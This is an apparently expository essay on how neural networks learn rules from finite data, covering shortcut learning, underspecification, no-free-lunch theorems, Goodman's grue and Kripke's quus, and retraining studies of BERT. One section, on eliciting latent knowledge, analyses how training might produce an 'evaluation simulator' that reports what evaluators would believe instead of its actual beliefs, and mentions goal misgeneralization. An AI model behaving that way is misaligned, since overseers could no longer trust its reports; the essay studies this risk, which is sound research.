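# What underspecification and shortcut learning show about how AI systems learn human concepts

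## How a network learns a rule from examples, and what the examples leave open

Machine learning systems learn rules from examples. To build a system that recognises cows, a programmer supplies thousands of labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. Usually many different rules would fit. Underspecification means that a training procedure could return many rules that do equally well on examples like the training examples but behave differently elsewhere. Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to rely on a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in training, such as the grass around the cow. Both affect whether an AI system that has learned a human concept from examples will apply it as people would.

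### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed most of the problem with a small task. They made 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a single star and half a single moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so they contained more white pixels. The shape, the location or the number of white pixels was therefore enough on its own to label every image correctly.

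They then trained a neural network on these images. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which start at random values. During training, the network guesses a label for each image in a batch (here, 100 images). A loss function measures how far the guesses are from the correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the result is a predictor, a rule that maps any image of the right size to "star" or "moon". This network had a plain design of three fully connected layers, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. After five passes through the images, it labelled all of them correctly.

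That alone is weak evidence, because a network can memorise its training examples. Engineers usually check by measuring accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were set aside from training. The network did well on these too. But the held-out stars also sat in the top right and bottom left, so a predictor could classify every image correctly using either location or shape. Even a million more held-out images would not show which one the network used, since they would all have the same pattern.

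To find out which rule the network was following, Geirhos and colleagues needed out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source or situation than the training data. They placed 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons anywhere on the canvas, and accuracy fell to 51.0%, about what guessing would give. The network was probably still following location, not responding at random. Roughly half of the moved shapes landed in quarters where the network had seen them before and was reliable. To end up near 50% overall, it must have got almost all of the others wrong, as a predictor that goes by location would. A stress test is an evaluation like this one, built to reveal which rule a predictor follows when held-out accuracy cannot.

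Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into four nested sets. The largest contains every rule that maps images to labels, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, some of which are lookup tables that fail on any image they do not list. The third contains the rules that also pass the held-out test, and the fourth contains the intended rule, the one the designers want the model to learn. A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the fourth, so it scores well on held-out data but fails on out-of-distribution data, where the intended rule succeeds.

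| Rule | Training images | Held-out images | Locations randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Lookup table of the 4,000 images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

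Nothing in the 4,000 images marks shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", but add that people tend to have firm expectations about it. If the designers had wanted to detect which quarters of the image an object occupies, the same network with the same weights would have succeeded, and they would have called shape the shortcut.

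### What settles the choice

The examples cannot explain why the network learned location, because they fit all three rules equally well. The explanation must be its inductive bias, which Mitchell defined in 1980, in a passage quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". This includes the architecture, the loss function and the optimiser. Geirhos and colleagues count the training data as a fourth component, which makes sense for a list of everything that shapes the outcome. Mitchell's narrower usage is better here, because the question is why a network learns one rule when the data fit several.

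We can roughly reconstruct how the bias worked for the stars and moons, although Geirhos and colleagues did not test this account. A fully connected network has separate weights for each of the 40,000 pixels. It can classify by location with one weighted sum, in which white pixels in two of the quarters count towards "star" and white pixels in the other two count towards "moon". Classifying by shape is much harder, because what the network learns about an outline in one corner does not carry over to another. Counting white pixels also takes only a sum, but the totals for stars and moons differ only because the shapes differ in size, so location separates the classes more cleanly. The loss function probably contributed too. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Location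 gave the right answer on every image, so little error remained to move the weights towards another rule.

The same researchers also trained a convolutional network on the same images. A convolutional network slides one set of small filters across the whole picture. Theirs then averaged the filters' responses over all positions, which discards most information about where things are. It scored 100% both in training and on the moved shapes, so changing the architecture led to a different rule from the same data.

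The experiment does not establish that the convolutional network learned shape, because the test moved the shapes without changing the relation between shape and size. A network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%, and averaging over positions makes counting easy. Randomising the sizes would distinguish learning shape from counting pixels. Passing one stress test rules out the shortcut that the test targets, but a network may still use another.

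A preference for simple rules does not reliably pick out the intended one either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example with strings of 0s and 1s. The target rule accepts balanced strings, such as 01, 0011 and 000111, and the training set contains every string of up to four characters. A rule that checks whether the string is 01 or 0011 gets every training case right but rejects every longer balanced string.

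Even the size of the training batches can affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to classify coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour early in training and the digits themselves only later, and smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour. The paper's theoretical explanation makes the strong assumption that the network already contains one subnetwork for each cue, but the experiment does not depend on it.

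Chance partly determines which rule a network learns. The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights, and often with different answers. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on several standard datasets. They varied the starting weights, the order of the examples or the dropout pattern (which units training temporarily switches off) while holding the other two fixed. Among networks with near-equal accuracy, they measured the share of inputs on which at least two networks disagreed. Different starting weights often produced the most disagreement, even though they also tended to leave fewer networks close to the best accuracy. Even on ordinary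 test data, two equally accurate networks can make their mistakes on different images.

### Underspecification and structural conflict

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, turned the general situation into a definition. Let $P$ be the training distribution, the source of both the training and the held-out examples. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its average loss on that source:

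$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. A test on held-out examples estimates this quantity. Let $F^*$ be the set of predictors the training procedure could return with risk close to the lowest achievable. The procedure is underspecified when $F^*$ contains many predictors, and this causes trouble when those predictors behave differently on inputs from outside $P$. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plainer account of the same work, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those their procedure enforces. Held-out testing enforces accuracy on $P$. If the engineers also want a predictor that ignores location, they may get one, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

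Some failures outside the training source have a different cause. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery, and the ink then shows up in the photograph. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in the European market. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 of them benign, with and without ink. Without ink, the network correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign lesions (its specificity) and raised 17 false alarms. With ink beside the same lesions, specificity fell to 45.8%, and false alarms rose to 58. When the researchers cropped out the ink, only 3 false alarms remained, fewer than on the photographs without ink, so cropping probably helped in some other way as well.

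The study suggests that the training images "may have" taught the network to associate ink with melanoma, because ink appeared mostly next to melanomas in them. Suppose they did. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the visible lesion alone allows 90% accuracy on the training source, and that the ink raises this to 95% because doctors mark lesions they find suspicious. Then any predictor that gets near 95% has to use the ink. In this structural conflict, the most accurate predictor on the training source must use a misleading cue, so better fitting makes the problem worse. More photographs from the same clinics would only strengthen the association, and predictors that used it would score higher on held-out images from those clinics.

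The stars and moons contain no such conflict. Shape alone gives perfect accuracy, so the network gained nothing on the training source by using location instead. The designers could have had the intended rule without losing any accuracy there, if they had found a way to specify it.

Retraining helps tell the two causes apart. If the cause is a structural conflict, every accurate copy of the model depends on the misleading cue, so retraining with new random seeds should reproduce the defect. If the cause is underspecification, copies with the same held-out accuracy should differ on a stress test, as D'Amour and Heller found in every domain where they tried this. Fixing underspecification requires a further criterion for choosing among equally accurate predictors, while fixing a structural conflict requires different data or a different objective and may lower held-out accuracy somewhat.

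If every retrained copy shows the same defect, it is less safe to infer the cause, which could be a structural conflict or a strong inductive bias. For example, a fully connected network might well learn location from the stars and moons under every seed. Strictly by the definition, its training procedure would then hardly count as underspecified, because it would keep producing the same kind of predictor even though the data left the rule open. Changing the architecture reveals that the data left it open, as switching to the convolutional network did.

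Real cases can also be messier than the division suggests. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, added blue and purple dots to pictures of skin and showed them to a version of OpenFlamingo, an openly available model that handles images and text. The dots raised the probability the model assigned to "malignant". On darker skin this happened whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on lighter skin it happened only without them. So the same trained model can rely on a cue under one prompt and not under another.

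The word "shortcut" covers both causes, and its meaning varies between papers. Li and colleagues say that the field still has no unified formal definition, and they list three in use: a feature that works on held-out data but fails elsewhere, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that, during training, the misleading cue carry information about the label that the core feature lacks. Ink meets this condition whenever the lesion's appearance leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, but location doesn't, because the shape already determines the label. The network still lost half its accuracy by relying on location. The broader definition of Geirhos and colleagues covers both cases, as well as the classifier that seemed to recognise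 pneumonia in X-rays but was partly recognising the hospital.

### From shapes to concepts

To test whether a network classifies stars by shape or location, a designer can move them around the canvas and see what happens. Concepts such as "helpful" and "honest" are harder to test this way because the competing cues are much less obvious. If the answers that people labelled helpful also happened to be long and agreeable, a model could learn length and agreeableness instead of helpfulness, just as a network could learn location instead of shape. The model could score very well on held-out labels without anyone knowing which it had learned. The extension of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies, and a finite list of labelled examples covers only a small part of that set. When a model has learned "cow", "helpful" or "honest" from examples, what determines how it classifies a case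 unlike them?

Such a verdict can be open for two reasons. A concept is undetermined by the data when several rules fit every training example but disagree about new cases. This happened with "star", even though any person could have said which of the moved shapes were stars. A case is indeterminate in human usage when the way people already use the concept doesn't settle it. Whether it is dishonest to leave out a fact that nobody asked about may be such a case.

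## Why finite data fit many rules: the formal and philosophical arguments

The images of stars and moons were designed to fit several rules, but ordinary data often do so without being designed to. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic to show that this can happen even when the learner already has the right equations and only has to estimate two numbers.

### Two epidemics that start alike

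The model divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible ($S$), the infected ($I$) and the recovered ($R$), and describes how the three groups change over time:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{I}{N} S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ measures how fast infected people pass the disease on, and $D$ is the average number of days they stay infectious. A forecaster who has counts of infected people up to today must work out $\beta$ and $D$ and then run the equations forward.

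Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The counts determine only this difference, so every pair of values for $\beta$ and $D$ that gives the same difference fits them equally well.

The following example is our own calculation from these equations. Suppose one disease has a transmission rate of 0.2 a day and lasts 10 days, while another has a rate of 0.6 and lasts 2 days. Both grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, so in both cases the number of infected people doubles about every seven days. They differ in $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people one patient infects when everyone else is susceptible. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to $1/R_0$, because from then on each patient infects fewer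 than one other person on average. Solving the equations up to that point gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

$$\frac{I_{\text{peak}}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.2 a day | 0.6 a day |
| Duration $D$ | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth, $\beta - 1/D$ | 0.1 a day | 0.1 a day |
| $R_0 = \beta D$ | 2 | 1.2 |
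| Share infected at the peak | about 15% | about 1.5% |

In a city of a million people, that means roughly 153,000 or 15,000 people infected at once, and nobody could tell which from the early counts.

D'Amour and colleagues ran a simulation in which two fits matched the early counts equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. They found the parameters by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error, and the forecast depended on the starting guess for $D$. A programmer might pick that guess for convenience, not because of anything known about the disease. The failure wasn't due to wrong equations, because the researchers generated the data from the same model they fitted.

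More precise early counts would only improve the estimate of the 0.1. Epidemiologists need a different kind of evidence, such as measurements of how the virus behaves in patients, which help estimate $D$, or surveys of who meets whom, which help estimate $\beta$.

### Equal accuracy, different weak points

The epidemic model has two unknowns and, in effect, one equation. Neural networks are often in a similar position on a much larger scale, because they have more adjustable weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues worked out one consequence mathematically, for a simplified network whose output is

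$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T} \sigma(Wx)$$

Here $x$ is a list of input numbers. The matrix $W$ turns it into a set of features, and a fixed function $\sigma$ acts on each of them. The entries of $W$ are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the weights $\theta$, which combine the features into a prediction. The correct answers come from a simple rule, a weighted sum of the inputs. Once there are at least as many features as training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit every example exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest overall size.

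Drawing $W$ at random twice gives two networks. In the limit analyzed, where the numbers of examples, features and inputs all grow in proportion, the two networks have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, yet their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows. The researchers then shifted every test input by the same small amount, in a direction chosen to hurt one network. That network's risk rose up to about threefold, while the same shift left a network with an independently drawn $W$ nearly unharmed. Every network trained this way has such a direction, and the random draw determines it. Simulations with 80 input numbers agreed with the analysis.

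A designer could therefore test a hundred of these networks on held-out data, find no difference between them, and still not know which input changes each would tolerate. But the shifts in this analysis are worst cases, computed from the targeted network's own random weights. A new hospital or a different camera changes the inputs for reasons unrelated to those weights, and the change might not be in a damaging direction at all. D'Amour and colleagues argue that practical systems have the same problem under shifts that matter in use, and the evidence for this claim has to come from their retraining experiments.

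### No free lunch

Both examples depend on a particular model, but the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, cover every learning algorithm. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a learner that predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories and $2^7 = 128$ possible learners, since a learner is defined by its prediction for each of the seven pasts it might face.

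Each of the 128 gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. Whatever a learner predicts for tomorrow, half of the histories that are still possible contradict it. So, averaged over the eight histories, a learner that expects tomorrow's oatmeal to be like today's does no better than one that expects the opposite.

The same counting works for classification. Suppose a bowl has three yes-or-no features (hot, bright, smelly), which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has seen six of them with their labels. There are four ways to label the other two. Whichever one the learner picks, it is right about both bowls in one of the four possible worlds, right about one bowl in two worlds, and wrong about both in the last. In general, for two labels and a training sample $S$ that leaves some inputs out,

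$$\mathbb{E}_{Q \sim \mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{S \sim Q}\big[\mathrm{err}_Q(A, S)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every algorithm $A$. Here $Q$ is a possible relation between inputs and labels, $\mathcal{U}$ gives all such relations equal weight, and $\mathrm{err}_Q(A, S)$ is the error rate, on inputs outside the sample, of the predictor that $A$ learns from $S$.

The theorem doesn't establish that all learning algorithms are equally good, though people often summarise it that way. The result depends almost entirely on $\mathcal{U}$. If every labelling of the unseen bowls is equally likely whatever the six seen bowls were like, then, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, the training data provide no evidence about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the uniform distribution an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

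Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems don't recommend the uniform distribution, and treats it as a tool for comparing algorithms. But he argues that anyone who favours a particular algorithm must give reasons to think real problems are of the kind that suits it, and that observing that they are not uniformly distributed is not enough. His example is cross-validation, the practice of choosing between algorithms by their accuracy on data held back from training. Anti-cross-validation instead picks the algorithm that did worst on those data, yet averaged over all possible problems it performs as well as cross-validation. Scientists trust cross-validation anyway, and Wolpert argues that this trust rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

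One candidate for the missing argument is simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can output a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Nearly all datasets drawn uniformly at random are similarly patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real problems disproportionately generate simple data and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. In their experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights were biased toward generating low-complexity sequences.

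This is a good reply to pessimism about learning in general, and may partly explain why one kind of network works on so many problems. It helps much less with the stars and moons, where location and shape are both simple rules. An algorithm can suit the world well enough to predict it and still learn a rule its designers did not want.

The theorems still show that any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions must have an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't find this alarming, because many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules chosen in advance. Learning theory can then show that picking the best-fitting candidate is a sensible way to use the set. This justification is relative to the set, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no set has an absolute justification, since any set is a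 bad choice in some situations. If the set contains both the location rule and the shape rule, the guarantee holds whichever one the algorithm picks, because it concerns error on data from the training source.

For the same reason, the theorems matter less to underspecification than their fame suggests. They average over every way of labelling the unseen inputs, including those on which held-out accuracy would be very poor. Engineers routinely discard rules that fail held-out tests, so the problem of underspecification concerns the rules that pass.

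### Grue

Nelson Goodman raised a closely related problem in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with a gemologist who has examined many emeralds and found all of them green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but for an emerald first examined after $t$, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

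Goodman answers the objection that "grue" mentions a date by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before $t$ and blue, or not so examined and green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen". The definitions are symmetrical, so nothing in the grammar or logic of the two languages shows that "green" is the predicate to use.

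David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why past regularities should continue at all. Goodman sets that question aside and asks which regularities people should expect to continue, given that every set of observations exhibits so many. His example uses a date, but the same problem arises with any condition that never varied in the training data. If every training photograph of an emerald was taken indoors, the rule that emeralds are green indoors and blue outdoors fits all of them.

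### Quus

Saul Kripke moved the problem from predictions to meanings in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the argument as follows. Suppose a woman has never added numbers larger than 57 (everyone has some such limit). Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, which gives the same result as addition when the numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the sums she has done fit this suggestion, so the problem is to identify what fact about her makes it wrong.

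She might say that she learned a general procedure, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But she also learned "count" from a finite number of cases, so the sceptic can give it a deviant reading too. The sceptic allows her perfect memory and complete access to the facts about her own mind and behaviour. The sceptic concludes that if she still can't point to a fact that made addition the rule she was following, there is no such fact. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and most of the later literature tries to find where the argument goes wrong.

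Goodman's gemologist wants to know which rule the evidence supports, while Kripke's woman has all the evidence and still can't say what makes one rule hers. Both problems come up when an AI system learns "honest" from labelled examples. The learner has to infer a rule from the labels, which is Goodman's problem, and there has to be a fact about which rule the people who supplied the labels meant, which is Kripke's. People agree about 68 + 57 without difficulty, though if the sceptic were right, human usage would leave the answer indeterminate, along with every other new case. A correct theory of meaning should allow that human practice settles many cases nobody has considered yet.

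### Which replies could help a machine

Goodman's own solution is entrenchment. We have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue", so where the two hypotheses conflict, he favors the one with the better-entrenched word. This describes how people choose, and Goodman thought there was no deeper justification. A network that starts from random weights has no such history, but it may acquire something like it from training on human writing, since people often write about green things and write about grue things almost only in philosophy.

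David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that the things which have them really are alike, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use. On this view, "plus" means adding rather than quadding because, in his phrase, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Paul Boghossian objects that no single notion of naturalness seems to cover both physical properties like green and mathematical functions like addition. Even if Lewis is right about what "plus" means, his theory doesn't explain how a learner would find the natural property. Someone would have to build a preference for it into the training.

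Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* shows a weakness in the appeal to simplicity. For any theory, however contrived, one can define a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when the theory's equations hold, and then write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Simplicity therefore depends on the language used, just as the oddness of "grue" did. Scorzato notes that no solution to Goodman's riddle has won wide acceptance in 70 years and proposes one based on measurement. It requires a theory to come with a set of quantities that people can measure directly, where a single direct measurement gives one central value with a connected range of error. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". For most real theories Ξ fails this requirement, so the short formulation doesn't count.

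The choice of language doesn't arise in the same way for a neural network, because its inputs and architecture already make some rules easier for it than others. Simplicity is therefore the most usable of these replies for a machine. But a rule that is simple for the network may not be simple for people. Location, for example, was probably much simpler than shape for a fully connected network.

Kripke had a different objection to simplicity. He argued that it can't explain how people know what they mean by "plus", because they know this without comparing hypotheses about their own past behaviour. This seems right about people, but it doesn't count against simplicity as a guide for machine learners, which have to infer someone else's rule by comparing hypotheses.

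Entrenchment, naturalness and simplicity would all work as inductive biases, but they were designed to exclude bizarre rules like grue and quus, and the shortcuts that machine learning systems learn are mostly ordinary. "Top right" is about as entrenched as "star-shaped", and violet ink is as natural a property of a photograph as anything about the mole. A learner that rejected every grue-like rule could still classify by location instead of shape.

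Another kind of reply is that the woman may mean addition because she is disposed to give the sum, both in this case, where she would answer 125, and in others. Kripke raises three difficulties. First, human dispositions cover only finitely many cases, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add before dying. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes, and if their dispositions determine which rule they are following, every systematic mistake becomes a correct application of some other rule. Third, her dispositions determine only what she *would* answer, not what she *should* answer if she means addition.

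Simon Blackburn answered the first difficulty by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there, so people may also have dispositions about enormous numbers. Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without becoming a different sort of thing, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers.

The first difficulty is smaller for a trained network, because its weights fix an output for every input it accepts, and engineers can copy it and run it on as many inputs as they like. The difficulty about mistakes remains. The star-and-moon network's behaviour fits both a network that follows location perfectly and one that follows shape very badly, and only the designers' purpose makes its answers errors. Facts about dispositions are therefore useful to people who examine a model after training, but the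 learner can't use them to work out which disposition to acquire.

The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf appeals to the community. People say Jones means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and her mistakes aren't bizarre. Critics such as Boghossian reply that following this convention is itself following a rule, so the convention can't explain what rule-following is.

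The appeal to community agreement works better as practical advice for machine learning than as philosophy. A community that keeps correcting a model supplies new labels wherever the model's answers look wrong. But held-out accuracy already measures whether a model agrees with us in enough cases, and the network that classified by location would have passed that test until someone moved a star. The method also needs people who can recognise a bad answer.

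### Honest answers and approved answers

People often want answers from an AI system because they can't find or check them themselves. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally defined the problem and proved that feedback on answers can't guarantee success.

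One of their examples is a model that judges computer code. An engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. These two policies give identical answers throughout training but differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Friedl and colleagues represent such situations as causal influence diagrams, graphs of the variables in an environment and the causal links between them. Some variables describe the world, one is the system's answer, and one is the utility, the score that training rewards. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest call that isn't truthful. Truthfulness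 and honesty coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, so rewarding true answers seems like a reasonable way to get honesty.

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions available for training, $U$ the utility that training rewards, and $\tilde{U}$ some other utility. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if, on every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose that the optimal policies for the two utilities differ greatly somewhere outside $\mathcal{S}$. A system that maximises $\tilde{U}$ everywhere is still optimal throughout training, so a procedure that might return any optimal system might return this one. It would competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and other researchers have produced it in experiments with simple agents.

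In question answering, the alternative to an honest system is what the paper calls an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training distributions, both systems score perfectly in training, so the feedback doesn't distinguish them. The theorem is that training may then produce the simulator.

It rests on several assumptions:

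- Training is indifferent between systems that are equally capable on the training distributions.
- The evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and that guess goes wrong on at least one distribution outside training.
- The developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Without this, it is hard even to say what an honest answer would be.
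- The system is right about whatever it directly observes, and it answers with a single best guess, not with probabilities.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes are learnable, for instance because the engineer always overlooks the same kind of bug, then every fully capable system reproduces them and is a simulator. The theorem also requires that the best policy change when the facts about the environment change, and that the system's answer affect nothing except its score. Even then, it holds for almost all environments, not all. Under these conditions, learnable mistakes create a structural conflict, and the best-scoring system is dishonest. If developers remove every error from their labels, training is instead underspecified, and the best-scoring system may still be dishonest.

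Friedl and colleagues say in their abstract that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty". That is defensible, since such feedback can't separate two systems that behave identically while they receive it. But the argument relies heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between such systems, and real training always has an inductive bias, which here includes whatever the model learned earlier. If that bias strongly favoured honesty, training might produce an honest system every time. It might instead favour the simulator, and the theorem gives no probability for either.

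### Existence and choice

Proving that a rival rule exists is much easier than finding a learner that adopts it. Nobody has met a person who adds by quus, although every child learns addition from a finite number of sums. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to produce actual problems on which anti-cross-validation wins, even though his theorem guarantees that they are as common as those on which cross-validation wins. We can infer very little about what a learner will do from the number of rules that fit, because learners don't pick among them at random.

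The epidemic forecast and the random-feature network come closer to answering the question, because they concern rules that a specified procedure actually returns. But both are small models, and the network failed only under an adversarially chosen shift. The star-and-moon network did adopt the wrong rule, but on images designed to permit it. How often large networks adopt wrong rules on ordinary data depends on their inductive biases, and researchers have to train the networks and test what they learned to find out.

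## Retraining the same model on the same data

The simplest way to find out whether a training procedure leaves open which rule a model learns is to run it more than once. If engineers keep the data, architecture and optimiser fixed and change only the random seed, any difference between the resulting predictors comes from an arbitrary choice. An engineer who chooses 7 instead of 8 as the seed, for example, doesn't intend to favour one rule for recognising cows over another.

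### The design

D'Amour and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol. They retrain a model several times, changing the seed or another arbitrary choice, and confirm that all the copies have nearly the same held-out accuracy. Then they run stress tests on every copy. Some tests compare accuracy between groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera. A third kind changes one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

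A spread in the stress-test scores could still have an uninteresting explanation, so the researchers check three things about it:

- Its size. The spread should be large compared with the spread in held-out accuracy, or with the gaps between different kinds of model.
- Its predictability. If the copies with the best held-out accuracy also did best on the stress test, engineers could find a good copy by ordinary testing. The researchers measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the copies in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.
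- Its regularity. The copies should differ in a consistent way, because random slips would also produce some spread.

### A hundred copies of BERT

An early example involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers usually adapted BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, targeted dataset. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier added on top to output the label.

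The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. They also shared many of their mistakes. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong, and all 100 got 6,526 right.

In MNLI, a sentence tends to share many words with the sentences it entails, so a predictor can do well by answering "entailment" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The stress test targets this cue. In the test pairs below, the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

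| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
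| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50%, because this test counts only "entailment" and "not entailment" as answers. A copy that always followed the word-overlap cue would score 0%. The averages are all below 50%, so most copies relied on the cue more often than not. Even the best copies were unreliable on sentences that people find easy. The seed therefore affected how strongly a copy relied on the cue rather than whether it mastered English grammar.

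By contrast, every copy failed on the passive sentences. Someone who looked only for variation between copies would find almost none there and might not notice that they had all learned the wrong rule.

McCoy and colleagues contrast this with Noam Chomsky's observation that children hear very different sentences and still end up with much the same grammar. The copies of BERT were trained on identical examples, starting from nearly identical weights, and still ended up treating simple sentences differently. If the contrast is right, people share an inductive bias about grammar that BERT lacks. That shared bias may be one reason people can rely on each other to extend a rule in the same way.

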